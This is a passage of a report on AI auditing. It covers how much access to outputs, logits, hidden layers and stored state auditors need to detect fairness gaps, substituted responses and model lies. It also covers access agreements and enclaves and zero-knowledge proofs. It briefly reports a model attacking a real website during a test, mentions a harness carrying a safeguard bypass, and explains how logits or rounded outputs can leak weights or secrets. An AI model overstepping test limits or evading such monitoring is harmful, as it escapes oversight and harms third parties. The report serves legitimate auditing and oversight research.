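The access an auditor needs seems to depend on the question. In the previous section's experiments, the three best tools on the 56 models with planted behaviours used only text. But on many of the models trained to forget hazardous biology, prompts recovered little of the knowledge, while tampering with activations or weights recovered most of it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much access each question needs.

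### The case against testing outputs alone

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the general case for giving auditors access to model internals. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had until then worked almost entirely from inputs and outputs. Auditors working this way can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and easily miss jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and backdoors. They also can't study a system's parts separately. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, for example, they learn nothing about the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a test does reveal a failure, the outputs give little indication of its cause.

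With weights and gradients, auditors can search for failures more efficiently. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models, including GPT-4, were found by running a gradient search on an open model and then reused on the closed ones. Auditors can also attack a model by changing its internal values directly, and they can be more confident in a model that withstands this than in one that withstands only changes to its input. Training data and the results of internal tests help auditors decide where to look.

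One of their examples concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence than transcripts that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. That is right in principle, but a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents the word somewhere. A classifier would therefore usually be able to tell, and the auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses the information.

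Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that auditors should get more access when an audit is meant to provide more scrutiny. They call white-box and outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor". Even with that access, an audit can lack computing power, expertise, a broad enough scope or independence from the developer. Anthropic, for instance, wrote after an audit by METR that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods.

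### How far queries alone can go

The main reply to this argument is that access is only one of several resources, and an auditor may be able to use the others to make up for limited access. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed researchers in 2023, and found that many evaluations needed only the ability to sample from a model, preferably after fine-tuning it. But the researchers they interviewed wanted evaluations to move beyond observed behaviour.

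In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested an auditor that could only query the models. They trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed risk factor. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, examined each copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same copy, which had the smallest reversed risk factor.

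Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model's output. In Liu and Yang's comparison on two neural networks, these formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in output when Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it could only query the networks.

These conditions favoured queries, because the models returned an exact score instead of a yes or no and the instructions named the three kinds of flaw. The comparison also does not show whether weights help to find flaws, because the two networks had no planted flaws. Astra also reported many minor problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, although most of the failed reports described real but small effects in the model. An auditor with query access can at least check such reports by sending more queries.

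### Varying three resources at once

To find out what access is worth, a researcher has to vary it while controlling the other resources. The game with a hidden objective didn't do this, because the winning teams had both the model's internals and its training data. In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published a method with seven steps:

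1. Choose an audit question and the quantity that answers it.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as the average error.
3. Design a probe, here a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can obtain and returns an answer. It learns from examples with known answers, and the researcher scores it on others.
4. Choose the resources to vary and the amounts of each.
5. Train and score a probe for every combination of amounts.
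6. Repeat this with other probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw level curves, which join combinations with equal scores as contour lines on a map join points of equal height.

They applied the method to three audit questions, each time varying access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the probe.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted response | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
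| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the response to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, logit, three hidden layers | Prediction, logit, three hidden layers | Text, summary of token probabilities, six hidden layers |
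| Number of queries | From 4 up to 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Numbers the probe can adjust | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Each level of access includes the levels before it, and access to the hidden layers starts with the one nearest the output. The study measures computing power by the size of the probe.

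### Fairness gaps need queries

If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, its fairness gap is 0.15. A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is unsurprising, since the gap is defined by the model's outputs and the main difficulty is having too few of them. Suppose the auditor of the lender sends 50 applications from each group and simply counts the approvals. The typical chance error in the difference is

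√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 50) ≈ 0.10

which is too large to measure a gap of 0.15 with any confidence. With 5,000 applications from each group, the error falls to about 0.01. The auditor then needs neither hidden layers nor a probe.

### Substituted responses need internals

In the second task, the developer cheats by running the model on a different input from the one the auditor submitted and returning that response. A lender could use this trick to hide a refusal by returning the model's approval of a similar application.

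Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries it had. An auditor who sees "yes" can't tell whether it is wrong without knowing what the model should have said.

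Averaged over the other two resources, the logit added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

The value of access also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer picked an input with the opposite prediction but a logit of similar size. In an earlier version, the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction. Those inputs tended to be borderline cases with logits near zero, so an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the logit alone.

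The developer in this experiment returned genuine activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking several layers would be harder than faking one output, but they didn't test it. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could expose the cheat without a probe by rerunning the query and comparing the results, provided the difference exceeds the noise floor.

A provider can also leave the input unchanged but substitute another model. The text tests described earlier detect this without access to the provider's system. In *API-TAIL*'s simulation, where the previous release answered 10% of ordinary requests, doubling the requests from 200 to 400 raised the detection rate from 69% to 93% if another company hosted the old release. The rate stayed at zero for the copy on the developer's own platform. An audit with 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees, so an auditor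 could easily afford more, but extra requests may not help if the test can't distinguish the two models' text.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider could recognize test questions and use the advertised model only for those. It discusses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can prove which program they are running. These could replace access to the provider's system, but only if the provider installs them.

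### Lies in four language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a public set of transcripts in which users ask a model whether a statement such as "Dakar is a name of a city" is true. A system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

The table gives average scores for the largest probe. "Without layers" means the probe receives the text and a summary of the token probabilities. "One layer" adds the hidden layer nearest the output.

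| Model | 100 transcripts, without layers | 3,000 transcripts, without layers | 100 transcripts, one layer | 3,000 transcripts, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

The first hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

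One resource can replace another if two different combinations give the same score. On Mistral, a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.883, and one with 180 transcripts and a single hidden layer scored 0.884. An auditor who can't get the layer could therefore ask for about 17 times as many transcripts. On Gemma, the ratio was about 30 to one. On Llama and Qwen, 100 transcripts with the layer scored higher than 3,000 without it, so no number of transcripts in the study could replace the layer. Because the results differ this much between models, a ratio measured on one can't be applied to another.

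These rates also depend on how well the probe uses its input. It received each text as word counts compressed into 128 numbers, which discards word order, and it had no reference data for checking whether Dakar is a city. In this part of Liars' Bench, the honest replies are correct and the lies are incorrect, so an auditor with a reference book could label nearly every transcript from the text alone.

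The probe also lost information because the researchers compressed the hidden layers to 256 numbers. With 3,000 transcripts, a simpler classifier given Mistral's uncompressed layer, along with the text and probabilities, scored 0.994, compared with the probe's 0.961. Better methods could therefore shift the exchange rate in either direction.

### Why more access sometimes hurt

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on kinds of lie that weren't in the probes' training data. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

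For one kind of lie, some probes did worse with access to all the hidden layers than with only the text and token probabilities. In these cases, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about weapons or hacking, and the model lies by choosing a different answer from the one it normally gives. On Llama, the probe scored 0.411 with the text, 0.570 with the token probabilities added and 0.492 with all the hidden layers. On Mistral, the scores were 0.455, 0.558 and 0.471. Qwen showed no significant decline. Access to the layers generally helped when models falsely denied knowing an answer or misdescribed their own character.

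According to the researchers, the probe learned features of the training examples that other lies don't share. For example, suppose one activation measures whether someone has told the model to lie, and a second measures whether the answer contradicts what the model believes. In training, lies average (5, 2) and honest replies average (0, 0). A linear probe based on the difference between these averages scores each reply as 5 × first + 2 × second. A lie that nobody asked for, (0, 2), scores 4. An honest reply with a slightly raised first value, (1, 0), scores 5, so it looks more like a lie. A probe with access to only the second activation couldn't make this mistake.

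Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the probe's average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 when it had access to the model's hidden layers, but raised the score slightly when it had only text or token probabilities. Using a larger probe raised the score by 0.030 on average.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that a tool's usefulness depends on the target. An AI agent looked for planted biases in medical models, with and without three tools that use internals. All three helped when the bias concerned race, but steering lowered the agent's score by 0.21 when the bias concerned age. An auditor should therefore try each tool on several kinds of planted fault, including some that were not used to develop the tool.

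### What the study leaves out

Each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might score higher. A poor score without access to hidden layers therefore doesn't prove that an auditor needs that access.

The classifiers in the first two tasks are also tiny, with five inputs and 865 parameters each. The largest fairness probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it audited, a ratio no auditor of a leading language model could match. The researchers also trained the fairness probe on 1,155 other models whose gaps they already knew, and the count of queries per estimate doesn't include this training.

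"Access" in the study means reading layers, and none of the tests involves state that a model carries over from one query to the next. The results therefore don't estimate how much auditors gain from being able to set, clear or restore that state. The gain could be far larger than the gain from reading layers. In the earlier example of a secret sequence of 20 digits, reading the stored count made the worst-case search about 91,000 times shorter. Researchers could apply the same seven steps to models with planted memory faults and treat the ability to clear or restore state as a fourth resource.

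### Questions and the access they need

The table below matches audit questions to the tests described so far. The last column gives the best substitute if the developer refuses access, though most substitutes are weaker.

| Audit question | What the developer must declare | What the auditor must read | What the auditor must set | What can stand in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two groups get different results? | The inputs the model uses | Predictions | Inputs | No substitute needed, only enough queries |
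| Does anything carry over between inputs? | Every store, and what counts as one input | Outputs, preferably logits | History, seed, fresh start | Many pairs of new sessions |
| Is the list of stored items complete? | Every item in a snapshot | Logits and state at each step | Full state, in a fresh process | The developer runs the test on histories the auditor picks |
| Does the same request repeat exactly? | Seed, batch invariance, chip, software version | Logits | Seed, temperature, other traffic, cache | Repeated requests, compared as text |
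| Does the service run the audited model? | Model version, number format, sampling settings | Logged text and seeds | Nothing | Text tests against a public copy, or trusted hardware |
| Did this response come from this input? | The model's design | Logit and hidden layers, including the first | Inputs | A third party reruns the input on a trusted copy |
| Can later tokens affect earlier ones? | Chunk and window lengths | Every layer's output | Exact tokens, caching off | Logits at every position, which detect a leak but can't locate it |
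| How much reasoning is hidden? | Loops per token, how loops use the cache, which steps count as readable | Number of times each layer runs | Number of loops | The developer's own depth figure |
| Does rejected content still affect an agent? | What a rollback restores | Retained and rebuilt caches | Cache contents | A new session with the same transcript |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Quantization and any unlearning | Outputs and activations | Weights, through fine-tuning | Prompt attacks, though a failed search proves little |
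| Is the model lying? | Any hidden system prompt | Text and one hidden layer | Prompts | More transcripts with token probabilities, or checking the facts |
| Does a hybrid assistant still use deleted information? | Every store, its lifetime, and what deletion clears | Logits, notes, KV cache, Mamba state | Seed and the contents of each store | A new account that never held the information, plus logs |

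### An assistant that should have forgotten

The assistant in the last row has attention layers and Mamba layers, and it keeps notes on its users in a database. Suppose a user mentions having diabetes and later deletes the note about it. The diagnosis could remain in a summary of the conversation, the KV cache or the Mamba layers' state, so the developer first has to declare which of these the delete button clears. The auditor can then proceed as follows:

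1. Run two sessions that differ in one sentence. In one, the user mentions diabetes. In the other, the user mentions a trip to Norway in the same number of tokens. Delete the resulting note in both.
2. Save a snapshot of every store in each session.
3. Ask both sessions for a dessert recipe with the same seed, and compare the logits. Repeat one session unchanged to measure the noise floor.
4. If the logits differ by more than the noise floor, go back to the snapshots and copy every store from the Norway session into the diabetes session. The difference should disappear. If it doesn't, the list of stores is incomplete.
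5. Put the diabetes session's own stores back one at a time. If the difference returns, the store just put back probably still contains the diagnosis.
6. Repeat the test without deleting the notes, and check that it detects a difference.

Step 4 replaces all the stores at once because two of them may contain the diagnosis, and if the auditor replaced only one at a time, the other could preserve the difference. Step 5 mixes stores from different conversations, so the auditor should also make the same swaps between two harmless sessions, as with the swap proposed for Jamba.

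If the Mamba state contains the diagnosis, the operator has to restore a snapshot from before the user mentioned the diagnosis or reprocess the remaining text, as after a rejected branch.

An auditor without access to the stores can compare answers from the user's account with answers from a new account that has no mention of diabetes. If the leftover information visibly changes one answer in 100, the auditor needs 299 independent questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. The auditor should ask some of the questions several turns after the deletion, because a deleted value can return later, as it did in the Transfiver test.

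*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes investigators who have a system's logs, prompts, retrieval stores and records of tool calls, but not the model's weights. They could use the logs to check whether the software retrieved the old note. But ordinary logs don't record the contents of the Mamba state, so the closest substitute is for the developer to run the six steps on sentences the auditor chooses.

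## Agreeing on access and protecting the model

An auditor who wants to swap the stored state of two sessions needs the developer's permission. Laws and standards support some requests for access, but developers have reasons to refuse, mostly secrecy. Several techniques let developers grant more access without handing over the weights.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act creates the strongest right of access, but only for officials. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check that its provider complies with the Act, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever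 is higher.

Private auditors have to rely on softer rules. Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, Appendix 3.4 gives evaluators the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results, where appropriate for the risk and the type of test. The appendix also treats 20 business days or more as enough time for most evaluations.

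The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, has published best practices for third-party evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Developers also publish guidance, such as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

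Article 92 doesn't mention determinism, recurrence or the resetting of state. Neither do the lists of access methods that Charnock and colleagues compiled from the Code, AEF-1 and company reports. An auditor who needs any of these would have to base the request on more general wording.

| Document | Wording that an auditor could use |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Access by suitable technical means, including source code |
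| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Evaluations must be reproducible |
| AEF-1 | Access must be sufficient for the characteristic under test |
| International best-practice document | Evaluators should design and record the full protocol, including how they query the model |
| OpenAI's playbook | Reports should describe the harness, because one that preserves state can change the result |

The AEF-1 wording is probably the most useful, because it ties the access an auditor needs to the question being investigated. An auditor checking whether an assistant forgets deleted notes, for example, probably needs to control the assistant's memory. The international document is less helpful here because it mainly covers automatically graded tests of ability and leaves out evaluations of agents, which often keep most of their lasting state outside the network.

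OpenAI comes closest to discussing state directly. Its playbook warns that a model may finish a long task only if the harness preserves state and retries failed actions. It also describes how testers from the UK AI Security Institute built a harness that carried a method of bypassing safeguards from one turn to the next. The playbook says reports should name the harness, tools, budget and safeguards, but it doesn't ask for a list of what the harness had stored when each test began.

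### Three access levels

The Code requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. It recognizes three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Queries before release, raw chain of thought, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning towards any goal, the filters themselves |
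| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, description of safeguards | Sampling settings, tool configurations, how the developer ran its own tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports, design of the agent software |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Release decisions that depend on the result |

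AL2 would let an auditor switch to greedy decoding, compute the probability of a particular output, and fine-tune a model to look for hidden abilities, but not train a probe, which requires activations. Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as grey-box access, and they include activations in their general definition of grey-box but not in their list for AL2. An auditor offered "AL2" or "grey-box access" should therefore ask for a list of what the access includes.

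The levels are based on what companies were publicly known to have provided, not on what each audit question needs. Even so, evaluators often got less access than the levels describe. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, compared with the 20 days in AL1. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could provide AL2 now with little risk to security, but they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement about which level is appropriate.

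Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, which rates how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommends AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible. An audit could have AL3 access and still justify little confidence, for example if the auditor can't check that the model on the company's server is the one customers use.

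### What outside assessors received in 2026

Access grew during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

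METR then published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. Eleven weeks is more than 50 working days, compared with the Code's 20.

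However, readers of the report can check little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that redactions had affected the evidence for them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

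A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December because the missing material could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason to keep the report from the public but not from a committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

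Byrne's distinction seems right. Redactions keep secrets from competitors, but they also mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. A second reader with the full text could check METR's reasoning without making that text public. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

OpenAI named its outside assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and company statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

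| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
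| Transluce, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, many transcripts, selected tests |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The models' internals |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers the promise unmet.

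Transluce's arrangement is longer than AL2 on Charnock and colleagues' scale, at about 30 working days before subtracting holidays, but its access to the models looks closer to AL1. The published terms include raw chains of thought and let Transluce's staff use some of their own tools, but don't mention activations, fine-tuning or control over stored state. Goodfire's researchers will analyse internal values, which no outside evaluator had publicly done on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote. But Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than an audit.

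The publication terms also limit what the public can learn. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Transluce will see at least one internal model but can publish results only for released models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management but part of the same organisation.

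The ban on publishing results for internal models matters because some problems appear long before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it. In July, METR published a proposal for outside investigations after such incidents, covering the questions to answer, the access this might take, and how to share the findings. Investigators need the checkpoint, logs and stored state from the time of the incident, and later access can't replace these if the company has kept only the latest version.

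### Why developers refuse

Developers' most serious worry is that an auditor who receives a copy of the weights could leak it or have it stolen. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case, but a developer could reasonably ask what would have happened if METR had been storing weights.

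Gradients can reveal weights even when the file stays on the developer's server. In the toy network from the first section, raising the stored number by 1 raises the output by 0.5, so the gradient of the output with respect to that number is 0.5, which is the weight. In a large network, each gradient mixes many weights, and recovering them is much harder, but Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered parts of models from gradients or outputs.

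Logits can reveal part of a model's architecture. In the last step of a language model, the software multiplies *d* internal values by a fixed table to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose *d* is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens. If the internal values are *a* and *b*, the logits might be

(a, b, a + b, a − b)

An auditor who sends three prompts might receive these logits:

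| Prompt | Logits |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
| Third | 2, 3, 5, −1 |

The third row is twice the first plus three times the second. Every further row is also a combination of the first two, so the auditor learns that *d* is 2. In a real model where *d* is 4,096, rows become redundant after 4,096 independent ones. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this idea to recover the whole final table of two older OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20.

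A developer can block this attack without withholding all logits. If the interface returns logits only for a fixed list of 100 tokens, at most 100 rows can be independent, so the auditor learns only that *d* is at least 100. The auditor could still measure the probability of a refusal that starts with one of a few words, but not the probability of an arbitrary sentence.

Misuse is a separate problem, because an auditor may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and a dishonest auditor could use it to plan a cyberattack. Honest auditors can also cause harm by accident. OpenAI describes a cybersecurity test in which a set-up mistake gave the models internet access, and the name of an invented target happened to match a real website. A model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. An access agreement should therefore cover the test environment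 as well as the model.

Auditors also remember what they see, so one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. No interface can prevent this, so OpenAI's protocol includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the information their role requires and closing temporary accounts automatically.

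Giving auditors access also takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions, review reports and keep the tested model running while engineers prepare the next one. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single liaison and standard terms. They conclude that existing safeguards can probably handle both the security and the staffing problems. That is plausible for AL2, but there is little evidence for AL3 because few outsiders have had that level of access to a closed model.

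### Sending the code to the model

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's code there. NNsight, an open-source Python library, already works this way for models with public weights. It can send requests to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service that runs large models for people who lack the hardware.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a certain direction in the activations affects how often a model refuses. The procedure is roughly as follows:

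1. The auditor's computer loads an outline of the model, which gives the names and sizes of its layers but not the weights.
2. The auditor writes a short program. It reads the output of layer 20 at the last token, adds a chosen vector, and marks the final logits for saving.
3. NNsight packs the program together with the prompt and sends both to the server.
4. The server runs the model. When the run reaches layer 20, the auditor's program receives the activations and passes back the changed ones.
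5. The model continues from the changed activations to the final logits.
6. The server returns the values marked for saving and discards the rest.

The auditor has now had read and set access without holding a copy of the model. The public service doesn't need to hide the weights, because anyone can download them, but the developer of a closed model would have to add a filter between steps 5 and 6 and probably restrict what the auditor's program can do in step 4.

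A simple filter would limit how much data the interface returns. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes a day, copying them would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. But this limit hardly protects smaller secrets. A system prompt may be only a few kilobytes, and a single list of activations reveals how many values represent each token.

For smaller secrets, the server can do more of the calculation. In the earlier probe example, a layer had the activations (2.8, 9) and the probe multiplied them by (2, 0). The server could return only the score, 5.6. An auditor could still recover the activations by applying the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same input, which would return 2.8 and 9. The developer therefore needs to limit how many different probes the auditor can apply to an input, or have the auditor fix the probes in advance.

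A program could also encode secret information in the digits of a permitted number. A result rounded to three digits has at most 1,000 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits of information. At 10,000 results a day, at most about 12.5 kilobytes could leak daily.

Rounding can hide differences the auditor needs to see, though. Two logits that differ by 0.00001 will look the same after rounding, and some of the tests for leaks and leftover state depend on differences that small. For those tests, the server can compare the full-precision values and return either "identical" or the size of the largest difference. To check whether later tokens affect earlier ones, the auditor needs only one such number per layer. If the number of layers is secret, the server can return one overall result and the developer's staff can locate any fault.

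An auditor who can read and change activations still can't control everything the system stores, so the developer has to add operations that start a fresh process, set the seed, and save, restore or clear each store. These operations don't have to reveal what is stored. For example, the server can label a saved state "snapshot 17" and return the label with a checksum. The auditor can then restore snapshot 17 into another session, or compare checksums to check that a clear command worked.

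Ordinary checksums can reveal simple values. If a store holds a count from 0 to 20, the auditor can compute the checksum of each of the 21 possible values and see which one matches. The server can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. Equal states still produce equal checksums, but the auditor can't compute the checksums of guessed values.

The auditor can't be sure from the interface alone that the results are genuine, since the developer controls the server. A positive control, such as setting a whole layer to zero and checking that the output changes, catches simple failures. This check wouldn't expose a developer who ran every request faithfully on a different model. Recomputing outputs on a trusted copy of the model would expose the substitution, but it requires someone to hold that copy.

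### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure enclaves, the trusted execution environments of the previous section, can also keep data secret. The chip encrypts an enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't normally read it. An audit could use one like this:

1. The developer and auditor agree on a program, including exactly what it may output, and compute a code from it.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement that contains the code of what it loaded.
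3. Each side checks the signature and the code. The developer then sends the key to the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the key to the encrypted test questions.
4. The program decrypts both, runs the test and outputs only the agreed results.

This also keeps the developer from training on the test questions, which an ordinary remote interface doesn't do.

In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 chip, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that protected mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. Organising the work is a bigger obstacle than this slowdown. Charnock and colleagues point out that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. Both sides also have to agree on the program in advance, which suits a fixed test better than an investigation where auditors choose each experiment based on the last result. Researchers have also extracted secret keys from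 several kinds of enclave by tampering with the machine, which in an audit would often be in the developer's building.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the auditor relies on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input. The auditor can check the proof quickly but learns nothing else about the weights.

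For a system with memory, the proof has to cover the stored state as well as the weights. If it covers only the weights, a dishonest developer could use the right weights with an empty memory. The developer must also commit to the starting state and prove that each new state follows from the previous one.

Producing the proofs is slow. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, an audit with 1,000 single-pass questions would take about 10 days on one machine, and long answers would take far longer. Newer methods are probably faster, but leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Proof systems also use whole numbers instead of the rounded decimals that chips normally use, so the network in the proof may differ slightly from the one customers use.

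| Method | What stays hidden | What the auditor must still trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at the developer's offices | Little from the auditor, much from the public | The developer's machines and records | Staff time on both sides |
| Remote interface | Weights, and any values the filter blocks | The developer's server | Building and checking the filter |
| Secure enclave | Weights and test questions | The chip and its physical security | Agreeing on the program in advance |
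| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and, if the developer wishes, stored state | The mathematics and the software that checks it | Computing time |

For most of the tests in this report, a remote interface on the developer's machines looks like the best choice today. It lets the auditor change plans, and its filter can strictly limit outputs without forbidding any operation. Enclaves and proofs make more sense for a few fixed claims that many people need to trust, such as which model a service runs.

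### A sample request

The request below is for the assistant in the previous section, which combines attention and Mamba layers and keeps notes on its users. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

Before testing, the developer declares:

- what counts as one input, and which parts of the network feed a stored result back into a later step
- every store that can affect a later answer, how long it lasts, and which stores the delete button clears
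- whether the same seed gives the same answer, and for which batch sizes, chips and software versions
- the number format, the chunk length of the Mamba layers and the window length of any limited attention layers
- every difference between the test system and the one that customers use

The auditor may then carry out these operations through the interface:

| Operation | What the server returns | Limit |
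|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh process with a chosen seed and sampling method | A session label | Isolated from real users and from the internet |
| Save, restore or clear any store, separately or together | A snapshot label and a keyed checksum | Contents stay on the server |
| Compare the logits of two runs | "Identical", or the largest difference | Full-precision comparison on the server |
| Apply a probe to one layer | One score | Ten probes, fixed before the test |
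| Change activations in one layer | The answer and the probability of a refusal | No activations returned |
| Fine-tune an adapter | Answers from the changed model | Adapter stays on the server until both sides agree to delete it |

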